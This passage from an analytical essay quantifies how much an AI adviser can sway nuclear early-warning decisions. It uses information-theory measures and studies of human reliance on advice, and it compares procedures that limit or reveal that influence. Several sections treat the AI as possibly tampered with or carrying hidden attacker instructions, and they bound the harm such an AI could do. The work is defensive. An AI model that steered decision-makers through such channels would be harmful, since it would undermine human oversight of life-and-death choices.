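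Leaving out S can hide the influence completely, as one of Clarkson and Schneider's small programs shows. In a nuclear version, an officer follows the sensors when the AI's rating is *low* and does the opposite when it is *high*. Suppose every combination of report and rating is equally likely. An auditor who compares only the ratings and the decisions finds no connection between them, because the officer convenes half the time after either rating. If the auditor also has the sensor reports, he can work out every rating from the decision, so the contamination is 1 bit, the most a yes-or-no decision can have.

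Contamination from repeated advice does not simply add up. In another of their examples, a user sees the last digit of a hidden binary number and later sees its last two digits. He has learned two bits, not three, because the second look includes the digit he had already seen. Two briefings based on the same AI assessment overlap in a similar way.

### Suppression

Clarkson and Schneider's second measure, suppression, is the amount of trusted information that fails to reach the output. They use three one-line programs to show that the two measures are independent. The table restates these programs for a warning display.

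| What the display shows | Does untrusted information get in? | Does trusted information get lost? |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor report next to the AI's rating | Yes | No |
| The sensor report, altered at random by a faulty circuit | No | Yes |
| The sensor report, reversed whenever the AI's rating is *high* | Yes | Yes |

The false alarm of June 1980 resembles the second row, since the faulty circuit destroyed information that the officers needed without any untrusted input.

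The journal version, *Quantification of integrity* (2014), measures two forms of suppression separately. Channel suppression is H(S | D), the uncertainty about the trusted input that remains for someone who sees only the output. Program suppression compares the actual output with the output a correct program would have given. It suits programs that are supposed to calculate something and not just pass a message on.

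If the watch officer is supposed to convene exactly when the sensors report a launch, his decision works as a channel for their reports. Suppose, for an exercise, that the sensors report a launch on half the nights, so that each night's report contains 1 bit. The share of that bit lost in his decisions depends on how the AI chooses its ratings.

| How the AI rates | Chance of convening when sensors are quiet | Chance of convening when sensors report a launch | Information lost |
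|---|---|---|---|
| Always *low* | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.54 bits |
| Always *high* | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.52 bits |
| In line with the sensors | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.18 bits |
| Opposite to the sensors | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.81 bits |

Clarkson and Schneider measure an attacker's power as the difference between the most and the least suppression he can cause. Their attacker cannot read the trusted input, so he could produce only the first two rows or a mixture of them, which gives him a power of about 0.06 bits. An AI that reads the sensor feed could produce any row, which gives it a power of more than 0.6 bits. Access to the sensors therefore makes the AI much more useful, but also much more harmful if someone has tampered with it.

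Repetition can reduce suppression. If each transmission of a message is correct with probability 0.9, sending it three times and having the receiver take the majority raises the probability of a correct result to 0.972. As with signatures on a warning, this works only if the errors are independent.

### The watch officer in bits

We find the contamination on a quiet night by fixing the sensor report at *quiet* and setting the AI's rating to *low* or *high* with equal probability.

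1. The officer convenes with an average probability of (0.01 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.105, which has an entropy of 0.4846 bits.
2. Someone who knows the rating is still uncertain about the decision. The remaining entropy is 0.081 bits after a *low* rating and 0.722 bits after a *high* one, which averages 0.4014 bits.
3. The difference, about 0.083 bits, is the contamination.

Capacity is hardly larger. The mixture of ratings that gives the most information has about 41% *high* ratings, and it yields 0.086 bits.

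A twelfth of a bit is a small amount of information, but the *high* rating makes the officer twenty times as likely to convene a conference and causes 19 extra conferences in 100 quiet nights. The number of bits is small mainly because he usually doesn't convene a conference after either rating, so his decision seldom reveals which rating he saw.

The contrast is greater for rarer events. Suppose a rating raises the probability of some decision from 0.0001 to 0.002, again a factor of twenty. The information falls to about 0.0008 bits, a hundredth of the earlier figure. If the decision were to launch a missile, this second case would be far worse than the first. The formula uses only probabilities and does not measure consequences, so it gives the same result whether the decision is to summon colleagues or to start a war.

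### Measuring the chance of a correct guess

Security researchers found a related problem with mutual information. In *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, Mestel (2019) retells an objection by Geoffrey Smith. Suppose a system reveals a whole cryptographic key one time in eight and otherwise reveals nothing. On average, seven-eighths of the key's information stays hidden, so the system looks fairly secure, but an attacker gets the entire key on one attempt in eight.

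Smith's alternative, min-entropy leakage, measures how much an output improves an observer's chance of guessing the input in one try:

L = log₂ (chance of guessing correctly after seeing the output ÷ chance before).

An observer who doesn't know the watch officer's rating guesses it correctly half the time. If he sees the decision, his best guess is *high* when the officer convenes and *low* otherwise. On quiet nights, he is right with probability ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.99 = 0.595. The leakage is log₂ (0.595 / 0.5), or about 0.25 bits, three times the mutual information.

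Mestel calculates a channel's capacity, its largest min-entropy leakage, by taking the highest probability that any input gives to each output, adding these probabilities and taking the base-2 logarithm of the sum. For the officer, the sum is 0.20 + 0.99 = 1.19. For any yes-or-no decision, it is 1 + δ, where δ is the largest change in probability that a different message can cause. The capacity is therefore log₂(1 + δ), so the officer's change of 0.19 corresponds to 0.25 bits.

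The remaining measure, the log ratio, is the natural logarithm of the ratio between a decision's probability under one rating and its probability under another. Computer scientists also use it in differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics without exposing individuals. The table shows three measures applied to both rows of the officer's table.

| Measure | Sensors quiet | Sensors report a launch |
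|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, both ratings equally likely | 0.083 bits | 0.085 bits |
| Largest change in probability | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Largest log ratio | ln 20, about 3.0 | ln 6, about 1.8 |

The number of bits is almost equal in the two columns. The change in probability is larger after a reported launch, where a *low* rating makes the officer fail to convene on 25 more nights in 100. The log ratio is larger on quiet nights because the starting probability is small. For a command, the change in probability is usually the most useful measure, since multiplying it by the harm of a wrong decision gives the expected harm. The log ratio is better for very rare decisions, where a large relative increase can look small as a change in probability.

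### A bound that needs no theory of the reader

All these figures require the officer's probabilities. Even without them, we know that an AI that can send only k different messages contributes at most log₂ k bits to any decision.

To derive it, let U stand for everything about the AI that might vary, including its training data, the reports it has read and any instruction that an attacker has hidden in them. The AI turns U into a message M from a list of k. The officer sees M and the sensor report, and makes a decision D. If he has no other way to learn about U, then for any fixed sensor report s,

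I(U; D | S = s) ≤ I(M; D | S = s) ≤ H(M | S = s) ≤ log₂ k.

The first step is the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. Someone who works only from a message can lose information about its source but cannot gain any. The second step holds because a decision cannot reveal more information about the message than the message's entropy. The third holds because the entropy of k possibilities is highest when they are equally likely, where it equals log₂ k.

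The derivation assumes nothing about the officer, so the limit holds whether he is tired, brilliant or easily frightened, and even if he misreads the message. A similar limit applies to min-entropy leakage. Mestel proves that a channel's output cannot improve an observer's guess about any secret behind the input by more than the channel's capacity, which is at most log₂ k for k inputs.

The bound is useful when the decision has many possible results. Suppose a planner chooses among 64 options, so the choice can carry up to 6 bits of information. An AI that can output only *low* or *high* contributes at most 1 bit. If everything else about the planner's situation and state of mind stays the same, changing the message can move him between at most two of the options, though those two might be no strike and the largest strike.

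The bound barely constrains a yes-or-no decision. Such a decision has at most 1 bit of entropy, and a choice between two messages is enough to supply it. An officer who convenes exactly when the AI says *high* receives 1 bit and gives the AI complete control. Min-entropy leads to the same conclusion, because a limit of L bits limits the change in probability to 2ᴸ − 1, which is 1 when L is 1. Replacing a long AI briefing with a single word would therefore not lower the bound on the AI's influence over whether he convenes, although it might help for other reasons, such as removing persuasive wording.

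### Counting the messages correctly

The list of k messages has to include every difference the officer could notice, whether or not the designers meant it as a message. Silence counts, and so does a message's arrival time. The table shows how quickly the limit rises. Its examples are invented, and the last row assumes the words can come in any order.

| What the AI can vary | Possible messages | Limit |
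|---|---|---|
| *Low* or *high*, once | 2 | 1 bit |
| *Low*, *high* or silence | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| *Low* or *high*, in any one of 60 seconds | 120 | 6.9 bits |
| *Low* or *high*, updated every minute for 30 minutes | About 1 billion | 30 bits |
| The order of 30 reports on a screen | About 3 × 10³² | 108 bits |
| A 200-word summary from a vocabulary of 10,000 words | 10⁸⁰⁰ | About 2,660 bits |

An AI that only ranks reports can therefore have far more room to influence a complex decision than one that updates a rating throughout a missile's flight. A free-text summary leaves so much room for influence that the limit rules out almost nothing.

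Repeated messages matter most when the AI can vary them freely. Mestel proved that when two users take turns on a deterministic machine of the kind Goguen and Meseguer described, the information passed between them over a long period grows either in proportion to the number of steps or only with the logarithm of that number. He calls the first case dangerous and the second safe, and shows that a computer can efficiently tell which applies.

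A rating that the AI can change freely every minute belongs to the dangerous case, allowing 60 bits over an hour. If the rating instead starts at *low* and the AI may raise it once but never lower it, an hour has only 61 possible histories, one for each minute in which the AI might raise it and one in which it never does. The limit is then log₂ 61, or about 5.9 bits. A second hour would add about 1 bit to this limit, compared with 60 bits for the rating that changes freely.

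The limit also fails if the officer hears about the assessment from a colleague who has read the full version, or if the AI chooses which sensor feed he sees. The derivation assumes a fixed sensor report, so an AI that can change the report has a second channel.

### Setting the sensor report and the rating

The bound doesn't require data about the officer, but the finer measures do. Ordinary records are a poor source of this data because they can make the AI's influence appear smaller or larger than it is.

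Suppose the AI always agrees with the sensors. The records then contain only quiet nights rated *low* and reported launches rated *high*. The sensor report determines the rating, so the contamination in the records is exactly 0. The records contain no cases of the other two entries in the officer's table, which show what he would do if the AI disagreed with the sensors. A command could therefore find no contamination in years of records and still be unprepared for the first night the AI is wrong.

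The opposite error, overestimating the AI's influence, arises when the AI and the officer react to the same bad news. An officer might ignore the AI and convene on 30% of quiet nights after an alarming intelligence call but on 1% of other quiet nights. If the AI rates the nights after alarming calls *high*, the officer will seem to follow its ratings.

A trainer can avoid both errors by setting the simulated sensors to *quiet* and picking the rating at random. Selecting quiet nights from the records would also hold the sensor report fixed, but it would not separate the rating from the other news that came with it. This requirement is not part of Clarkson and Schneider's formula. It is an inference from what the measure is supposed to show.

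This kind of testing is easy with software. *NIFuzz* (2025) describes a tool that runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs, detects forbidden flows and estimates how much information they carry. It also estimates conditional mutual information, the quantity used to measure contamination. For capacity, its firm result is a lower bound on how much information can get through. A guarantee needs a strict upper bound, which the tool does not provide even though it can rerun a program as often as needed.

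### Cadets and the public

No public dataset shows how warning officers respond to AI ratings. The closest evidence is in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. The public sample came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 and published in 2024.

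Each respondent looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. They completed five practice rounds and then ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds for each test picture. In most test rounds, after the respondent answered, an AI or a human analyst recommended an answer that was right or wrong at random, and the respondent could then change their answer.

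In the five easier rounds, the picture contained enough information to find the right answer. The main result is for wrong advice from the AI in these rounds. Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, do not overlap.

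If we assume that nobody would have changed their first answer without advice, these percentages convert directly into changes in probability. A wrong recommendation raised the chance of switching to it from 0 to 0.083 for cadets and from 0 to 0.182 for the public. (The first number matches the watch officer's bits only by coincidence.) The log ratio would be infinite because the starting probability is 0. The experiment can't test the assumption, because respondents who received no recommendation had no chance to revise their answers.

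The 516 cadet trials that Kahn and colleagues analysed roughly match the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. Someone who has already chosen the wrong answer cannot switch to it, so the true effect on people who began with the right answer was probably larger.

The same problem affects Kahn and colleagues' finding on algorithm aversion, the rejection of an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgment. They recorded it in about 45% of trials in both groups and concluded that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. But a cadet who was already right had no reason to switch, and counting him as averse would inflate the figure. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

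They suggest that military education and training in AI explain the cadets' advantage, though they say they cannot prove it. There is reason to doubt this explanation. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, about what guessing would achieve with two possible answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser. The statistical adjustment includes practice scores, but it may not fully remove such a large difference. After adjustment for the other factors, knowledge of AI also did not predict who followed wrong advice. Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study found a more complicated pattern, in which people with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, people with a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most experienced.

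Cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that it was still undergoing tests. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but the two kinds of adviser were equally reliable in the experiment, because chance decided whether each recommendation was right. The claim of extensive testing almost doubled the adviser's influence without any difference in accuracy, and a false claim would presumably have done the same.

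The design measures how often people act on a wrong recommendation, but not how often they fail to act because a system has given no alarm. At a warning centre, the second error could mean missing an attack.

### Players who discounted the machine

An exercise closer to nuclear decisions raised the opposite concern. In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) had experts in AI, nuclear command and conflict play advisers to a national leader in a crisis between four fictional countries. Over several rounds, the players decided whether to adopt AI, then dealt with AI that merged data, supported decisions, came under attack and helped choose targets.

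The players trusted advice from people more than advice from machines, and worried especially that an adversary might have corrupted the data. They accepted a tool for limiting casualties fairly readily, but a tool that assessed the risk of escalation was much more controversial. They were still willing to leave the systems running during the crisis, partly to see how well the systems performed.

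Wehsener and colleagues recommended further study of the gap in confidence but did not measure its size, so their exercise cannot fill any entry in a table like the watch officer's. Players who say they distrust a machine may still be influenced by it, since people often don't notice what has affected them. The group also included AI researchers, who asked many of the critical questions. Wehsener and colleagues thought decision-makers with little technical background would probably have produced very different results.

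Discounting a machine's advice can be as harmful as trusting it. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

### The weight of advice

When the answer is a number and not a choice, psychologists often measure influence by the weight of advice. A person makes an estimate, receives advice and gives a final estimate. The weight is

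(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that he moves after hearing it. It is 0 if he ignores the advice and 1 if he adopts it completely. Suppose an officer puts the probability of an attack at 10%, an AI puts it at 50%, and the officer then revises his estimate to 22%. He has moved 12 of the 40 percentage points, so the weight is 0.30.

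Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore used this measure in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In one experiment, people estimated a stranger's body weight from a photograph and then received identical advice from a supposed algorithm or from other people. On average, they gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when it was attributed to the algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to people. In another experiment, professionals who worked on national security for the US government gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. The professionals' response agrees with the distrust in the tabletop exercise, but the advice came from simple algorithms, not language models, which can give reasons and answer objections.

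A modest weight can still change a decision. Suppose the officer convenes a conference whenever his estimate exceeds 25%. If he starts at 10% and the AI's estimate is 50%, a weight of 0.30 moves him to 22% and he does nothing, while a weight of 0.45 moves him to 28% and he convenes. Even at a weight of 0.30, someone who controlled the AI could get him to convene by having it output 90%, which would move him to 34% if he gave the more extreme figure the same weight.

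### Why an average is not a worst case

A safety guarantee for a nuclear decision would have to cover the person who decides, the most influential message he might receive and the conditions of a real crisis. The experiments average results over many people and messages, under much less serious conditions.

The average over people hides how much they differ. The cadets' figure of 8.3% could mean that every cadet follows wrong advice about one time in twelve, or that one cadet in twelve always follows it and the others never do. Each cadet received only about one wrong AI recommendation in the easier rounds, so it is hard to tell from the data which is true. For a single leader, the change in probability would be 0.083 in the first case and either 0 or 1 in the second. The confidence interval is narrow, but it describes the group's average, not the variation among individuals.

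The experiment's messages were also less harmful than an adversary's would be. The AI recommended one of two answers, and whether it was wrong was random. An adversary who had tampered with an advisory AI would choose the moment and wording most likely to work on a particular person. The largest effect a message can have is at least the average effect, and it can be much larger if the AI writes freely.

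Higher stakes could change the result in either direction. Cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course grade for completing the survey, regardless of their answers. A President with ten minutes to decide might examine an AI's assessment far more carefully than the cadets did, or might rely on it because he had no time for anything else. The crew of the Vincennes disregarded a correct identification, so pressure doesn't always make people follow machines.

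Testing the decision-maker himself would solve the first problem, but showing that any effect is very small takes thousands of trials. Each message also needs its own trials, unless the tester has good reason to think it works the same way as one already tested. A command might be able to run enough trials for groups of duty officers and a rating with two values, but not for a President who reads free text, because the next summary will contain sentences that nobody has tested.

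## Procedures that limit or reveal the influence of advice

Exercises cannot show how a President would respond to an untested summary, but a command can still decide who reads an AI's advice, when they read it and what form it takes. Forensic laboratories, software companies and weapons inspectors already have procedures that keep one piece of information from affecting another. No public source describes a trial of these procedures with AI advice in a warning centre, so the case for using them there is inferred from other fields.

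### Recording a judgment before reading the AI's

Fingerprint examiners compare a print from a crime scene, often smudged, with a clear one from a suspect. An examiner who already knows the suspect's print may see its details in the smudges. This happened after the Madrid train bombings of 2004, when the FBI wrongly matched a print to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. The first examiner reinterpreted five of his seven original points to fit Mayfield's print, according to *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014).

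Linear sequential unmasking is a procedure that makes examiners work from the evidence to the suspect. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, proposed it as a stricter form of an earlier method. A watch officer could follow the same steps:

1. He reads the sensor data while the AI's assessment stays locked.
2. He records his judgment and how confident he is in it.
3. The system stores the record with the time and then shows him the assessment.
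4. He may change his judgment, but he has to record the change and the reason.
5. If he reverses a judgment that he had made with high confidence, a colleague who knows neither his conclusion nor the AI's reviews the sensor data.

Dror and colleagues also considered capping the number of changes or forbidding changes to high-confidence judgments. They did not want to ban all changes, because the new material may reveal an honest mistake.

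The officer's first record satisfies noninterference with respect to that night's AI assessment because he had not yet seen it, but his final judgment does not. The first record stands in for the missing second run, as the sealed statements did in the North case, and the difference between the two records measures the AI's influence on a single night. This measure is imperfect because he might have changed his mind after a second look at the sensors anyway. If his first estimate equals the AI's, the weight of advice is undefined, as Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues point out in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). The advice may still have made him more confident, so he should record his confidence again at the end.

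Ulery and colleagues gave 170 examiners 22 pairs of prints each, with software that enforced the order and recorded every change. Examiners had added or deleted details in the crime-scene print in 90.3% of the matches they declared. In the only false match, the changes were extreme, and the examiner had added almost all the matching details after seeing the second print. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that a reviewer should look for unusually large changes. Investigating every change would mean reopening nearly every match.

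*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the same order with an AI adviser. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the image, and eight had to record their own answers first. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

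Recording first reduced the influence of good advice as well as bad. On the findings where the correct answer was most certain, the radiologists who recorded first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly less often when it was right (94% against 96%). Both the differences and the study were small. For findings that threatened the animal's life, the order barely changed how often radiologists followed a flag, perhaps because they were already more careful with those findings.

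The radiologists who recorded their answers before seeing the AI's changed only 70 of 10,560, and they kept about 95% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. A watch officer might likewise defend his first record instead of reconsidering it. Confidence probably strengthens this tendency, though that helps if confident people are usually right. In an exploratory analysis of 27 participants, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's.

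The procedure fails without anyone noticing if the AI's output has already reached the officer by another route, such as a morning briefing or a display that merges sensor feeds. The officer can also defeat it by recording something vague. As Dror and colleagues say of forensic work, documenting a change makes bias easier to see but does not remove it.

### A second team that never sees the advice

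A command with enough staff can have both judgments at once by keeping a second team away from the AI. Computer scientists do this with programs. Secure multi-execution, which Devriese and Piessens introduced in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (2010), runs a program once for each security level. With the labels *trusted* and *untrusted*, it works like this:

- The trusted run receives the sensor report, and a default value such as *low* in place of the AI's rating. Only this run can write to trusted outputs.
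- The untrusted run receives both the sensor report and the real rating. It can write only to untrusted outputs.

The earlier program convenes a conference if the sensors report a launch or the rating is high, and it saves the rating in a log. When the sensors are quiet and the rating is high, the trusted run receives *quiet* and *low*, so it does not convene a conference. The untrusted run issues a call to convene one, but the system discards that call and keeps only the log entry.

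The method guarantees noninterference for any program, because the run that produces the trusted output never receives the rating. It is also precise, meaning that a program that already satisfied noninterference gives the same results as before. *Secure Multi-Execution through Static Program Transformation*, by Barthe, Crespo and colleagues, states both properties. However, a program that used the AI's advice to produce its trusted output can no longer do so.

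In the human counterpart, two teams receive the same sensor feeds, but only one also receives the AI's assessment. The teams work in separate rooms, and each writes down its conclusion before they have any contact. For a given sensor report, changing the assessment cannot alter the probability that the unexposed team reaches any particular conclusion, regardless of how its members think.

The unexposed team needs a procedure that does not depend on the AI. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) describes a program that hangs if its secret input is missing. Under multi-execution it always hangs, because one of the runs never receives that input. A team whose checklist requires it to wait for the AI's assessment would also get stuck, because the assessment would never arrive.

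The guarantee ends when a leader reads both reports. Let t be the unexposed team's conclusion and e the exposed team's. If the teams work separately, the probability of the leader's decision d is the sum, over all t and e, of

Pr(t | s) × Pr(e | s, a) × Pr(d | t, e).

The assessment a appears in the middle term. It therefore affects the decision unless the leader gives the exposed team's conclusion no weight.

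Suppose the exposed team behaves like the invented watch officer, while the unexposed team recommends a conference with probability 0.05 on quiet nights and 0.85 after a reported launch. The table gives the probability that the leader convenes a conference under each of three rules.

| Leader's rule | Quiet, AI says *low* | Quiet, AI says *high* | Launch, AI says *low* | Launch, AI says *high* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
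| Follow the unexposed team | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Convene if either team recommends it | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Convene only if both recommend it | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.81 |

Only following the unexposed team satisfies noninterference, and it makes the exposed team's work pointless. Requiring both teams to agree almost eliminates the AI's ability to cause a needless conference, but the leader then fails to convene one after 19% to 40% of reported launches.

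A leader who uses the exposed team's conclusion is making an endorsement. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Secure Multi-Execution* develops a version of the method that allows declassification, the counterpart of endorsement. Using two teams at least shows the leader what he would have heard without the AI. But two teams can disagree for ordinary reasons, so a difference on one night does not measure the AI's influence. A command could measure the average influence by randomly assigning people to the teams over many exercises.

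An unexposed team can also lose its independence easily, for example by hearing alarmed voices from the next room. A similar problem arose in April 2024, when an Oregon court refused to let prosecutors say that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions, because the second examiner had known those conclusions before starting work. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) cites the ruling and argues that such a check tends to repeat the original error.

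The number of teams doubles with each AI system that a command labels separately. Multi-execution needs a run for each combination of the labels in its input, according to *Multi-Execution Lattices Fast and Slow* (2021). Two systems would therefore require four teams (one that sees neither system, one that sees only the first, one that sees only the second, and one that sees both), and three systems would require eight.

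### Separating people by what they have read

A less demanding arrangement restricts what each person reads. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), David Brewer and Michael Nash formalised a rule from financial firms, where an adviser who knows one bank's secrets must not advise its competitor. The files on each company form a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict class. An adviser may open any one dataset in a class, but may not then open another in the same class. To stop indirect leaks, someone who has read one company's confidential data may not write to another company's files.

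A warning centre could apply the Chinese wall model by putting the sensor data on an event and the AI's assessment of it in one conflict class. An officer who opened either one could then not open the other, and his work would stay trusted. The low-water-mark rule would instead let him read both but mark everything he wrote afterwards as untrusted. If the officers don't talk to each other, the judgments of those who read only the sensor data satisfy noninterference with respect to the AI's assessment.

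This also requires staff. Brewer and Nash proved that a firm needs at least as many advisers as its largest conflict class has datasets. If that class contained the sensor data and a separate assessment from each of three AI systems, every event would need at least four officers.

Software companies use clean-room design to build a compatible product without copying the original. One team studies the original and writes a description of what it does. A lawyer removes any copied material from the description. A second team, which has never seen the original, then writes new code from the description. This resembles intransitive noninterference, with the description as the named intermediary.

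An American court accepted such work as evidence in *NEC v. Intel* (1989). Intel claimed that NEC had copied its microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. NEC asked an engineer who had not seen Intel's code to write microcode for the same job. His version had some of the disputed similarities to Intel's, and the judge found this compelling evidence that technical constraints explained them. His version was in effect the second run, since it showed what someone would write without access to Intel's code.

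In a clean-room arrangement for warnings, one officer would turn the AI's assessment into questions that sensor data can answer, such as whether the radar shows a track in a certain area at 03:10. A reviewer would remove any conclusions from the questions, and a second officer who had not seen the assessment would answer them. This keeps persuasive wording from the second officer, but the AI still influences which questions are asked, just as it could influence a decision by choosing among true reports. Asking the same questions every time would prevent this, but then nobody would follow up an unusual lead from the AI.

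Keeping groups separate can also block a warning. Before September 2001, American rules limited what FBI intelligence staff could share with criminal investigators, partly to protect prosecutions from improperly obtained evidence. *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) describes how, in August 2001, an FBI analyst told a criminal investigator at the bureau that he could not join the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who later helped hijack one of the planes. She had misunderstood the rules, which allowed him to take part. The Commission thought the FBI might have found al-Mihdhar if it had used more resources and a different approach. People under pressure may apply a complicated separation rule more strictly than its designers intended.

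### Restricting the AI to a few fixed messages

A command can also let everyone read the advice but limit the AI to a short list of messages, such as *low*, *high* and *cannot assess*, which the command chooses and defines before a crisis. During an event, a simple program outside the AI passes on only messages from the list, and sends them at fixed times so that the timing carries no information.

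Information barriers in nuclear inspections are a precedent for this. An inspector may want to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead, but the owner cannot let the inspector see a detailed radiation measurement because it would reveal the design. A detector and a computer inside a closed box take the measurement, compare it with agreed thresholds, and show only a green or a red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002. They planned to check whether plutonium was present, whether it was weapons-grade, and whether its mass exceeded an agreed minimum.

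The barrier declassifies only one bit about a secret. This protects secrecy well, because one bit reveals very little about the design, but it does much less for integrity. Under the capacity bound, one bit is still enough to determine a yes-or-no decision completely, so a false green light would deceive an inspector just as well as a false hundred-page report.

Inspectors call this problem authentication, which means making sure the box measures what it is supposed to. They can help design it, test it on known material, or pick one of several identical boxes at random and take it apart. These checks work because both sides have agreed exactly when the light should turn green, but nobody has an equally exact rule for when an AI should rate an adversary's intentions *high*.

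A short message can also strongly influence experts. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, the AI flagged a finding once its confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start reported 48% of the findings just above that threshold but only 20% of those just below it, even though the AI displayed almost equal confidence in both. Among radiologists who recorded their own answers first, the gap was smaller, at 40% against 25%.

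Fixed messages still have practical advantages because they contain no persuasive wording and a trainer can test each one many times. But they remove details that an officer could question, such as the number of missiles that made Petrov suspicious. An officer could recover some of that detail by opening the sensor data behind the message, as long as he chooses which data to look at.

### Disclosing the use of AI

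Shanahan proposes that national security leaders require explicit disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support the development of nuclear options. In the simplest form, every author ticks *yes* or *no*, and the answer stays with the document. Anyone who uses a document marked *yes* must also mark their own *yes*. This is manual taint tracking. It tells readers that there is an influence to look for, but does not by itself limit that influence.

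A yes-or-no label leaves out most of what he would want to know. The cases in the table are invented.

| What happened | Label |
|---|---|
| An AI translated one message, and a linguist checked the translation | Yes |
| An AI wrote the estimate of an adversary's intent, and an analyst signed it | Yes |
| Five analysts relied on the same AI summary | Yes, on five documents |
| An analyst read an AI summary and then wrote every word himself | No, if he thinks only the text counts |
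| An analyst used sensor software without knowing that it contained a language model | No |

The five documents could mislead a leader into thinking he has five sources. Dror describes the same double counting in court. A DNA examiner who knows that an eyewitness identified the suspect may lean towards a match, and the jury then hears the eyewitness's evidence twice, once directly and once through the examiner.

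The label also becomes less informative as AI use spreads. If half of all documents carry a *yes*, the label gives the reader an average of 1 bit of information, but if 97% do, it gives about 0.19 bits. Even an informative label may not make the advice less persuasive, since people in the earlier experiment found AI-written messages about equally persuasive with and without one.

A more useful disclosure would identify the system and its version, what it did, which sources it read and what a person checked. It would also state whether the author recorded his own judgment before seeing the AI output, and number each output so that readers could tell when two documents rely on the same one. Such a disclosure would not cover influence the author does not know about, including influence by Shanahan's indirect route.

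### Minutes or days

The time available determines which of these procedures a command can use. Under launch on warning, a state fires its missiles before the incoming ones land. Shanahan writes that this could leave leaders "mere minutes", while in other cases they may have days or weeks. According to estimates cited by the Congressional Research Service, a President who learned of an attack might have less than ten minutes to decide. President Kennedy, by contrast, saw the photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962 and announced his response six days later.

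| Procedure | With a few minutes | With several days |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgment first | One word and a confidence level | A full written estimate |
| Unexposed team | Only if it is already on shift | A separate staff can work from the original reports |
| Separation by reading | Only if each post has its assigned material in advance | Workable, but people have more time to talk |
| Fixed messages | Well suited, if prepared beforehand | Too coarse, since leaders will want reasons |
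| Disclosure | Readers can see the label but not follow it up | Staff can trace the AI's part and repeat the work without it |

Fogliato and colleagues expected the radiologists to take longer when they recorded a judgment before seeing the advice, but both groups averaged just over three minutes per image. Three minutes would still be nearly a third of a President's ten minutes, so an officer in a warning conference could record only a word or two. A disclosure label takes almost no time to read, but Shanahan warns that leaders in a crisis may be too rushed to ask what part AI played in the reports before them.

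Time pressure can also make advice more influential. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images had a time limit. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in about 7% of the AI-aided estimates. This did not happen more often under the time limit, but the resulting errors were larger, and the experts' estimates generally moved further towards the AI's. This supports the recommendation in the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* to test AI systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.

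### What withheld advice costs

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) explains that researchers distinguish over-reliance on AI, which is accepting wrong advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. A procedure that reduces one error can increase the other. In nuclear warning, for example, guarding against over-reliance could lead people to reject or delay a true report.

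Supporters of AI in early warning expect it to reduce errors. Saltini and colleagues think that combining data from several sensors will reduce false positives and confirm threats sooner, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests that faster processing could give decision-makers more time. These expectations are not test results, but the medical experiments show that they are reasonable. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, the AI was more accurate than either group of radiologists, so those who recorded their own answers first and kept them often rejected good advice. Rosbach and colleagues' experts were more accurate overall with the AI than without it, even though it made some of their judgments worse.

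Warnings have failed because people did not share what they knew. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two radar operators in Hawaii saw a large formation of aircraft approaching and telephoned an officer, but did not tell him how large it was. He was expecting a flight of American bombers, which he did not mention for security reasons, and told them not to worry. The attack on Pearl Harbor began about half an hour later.

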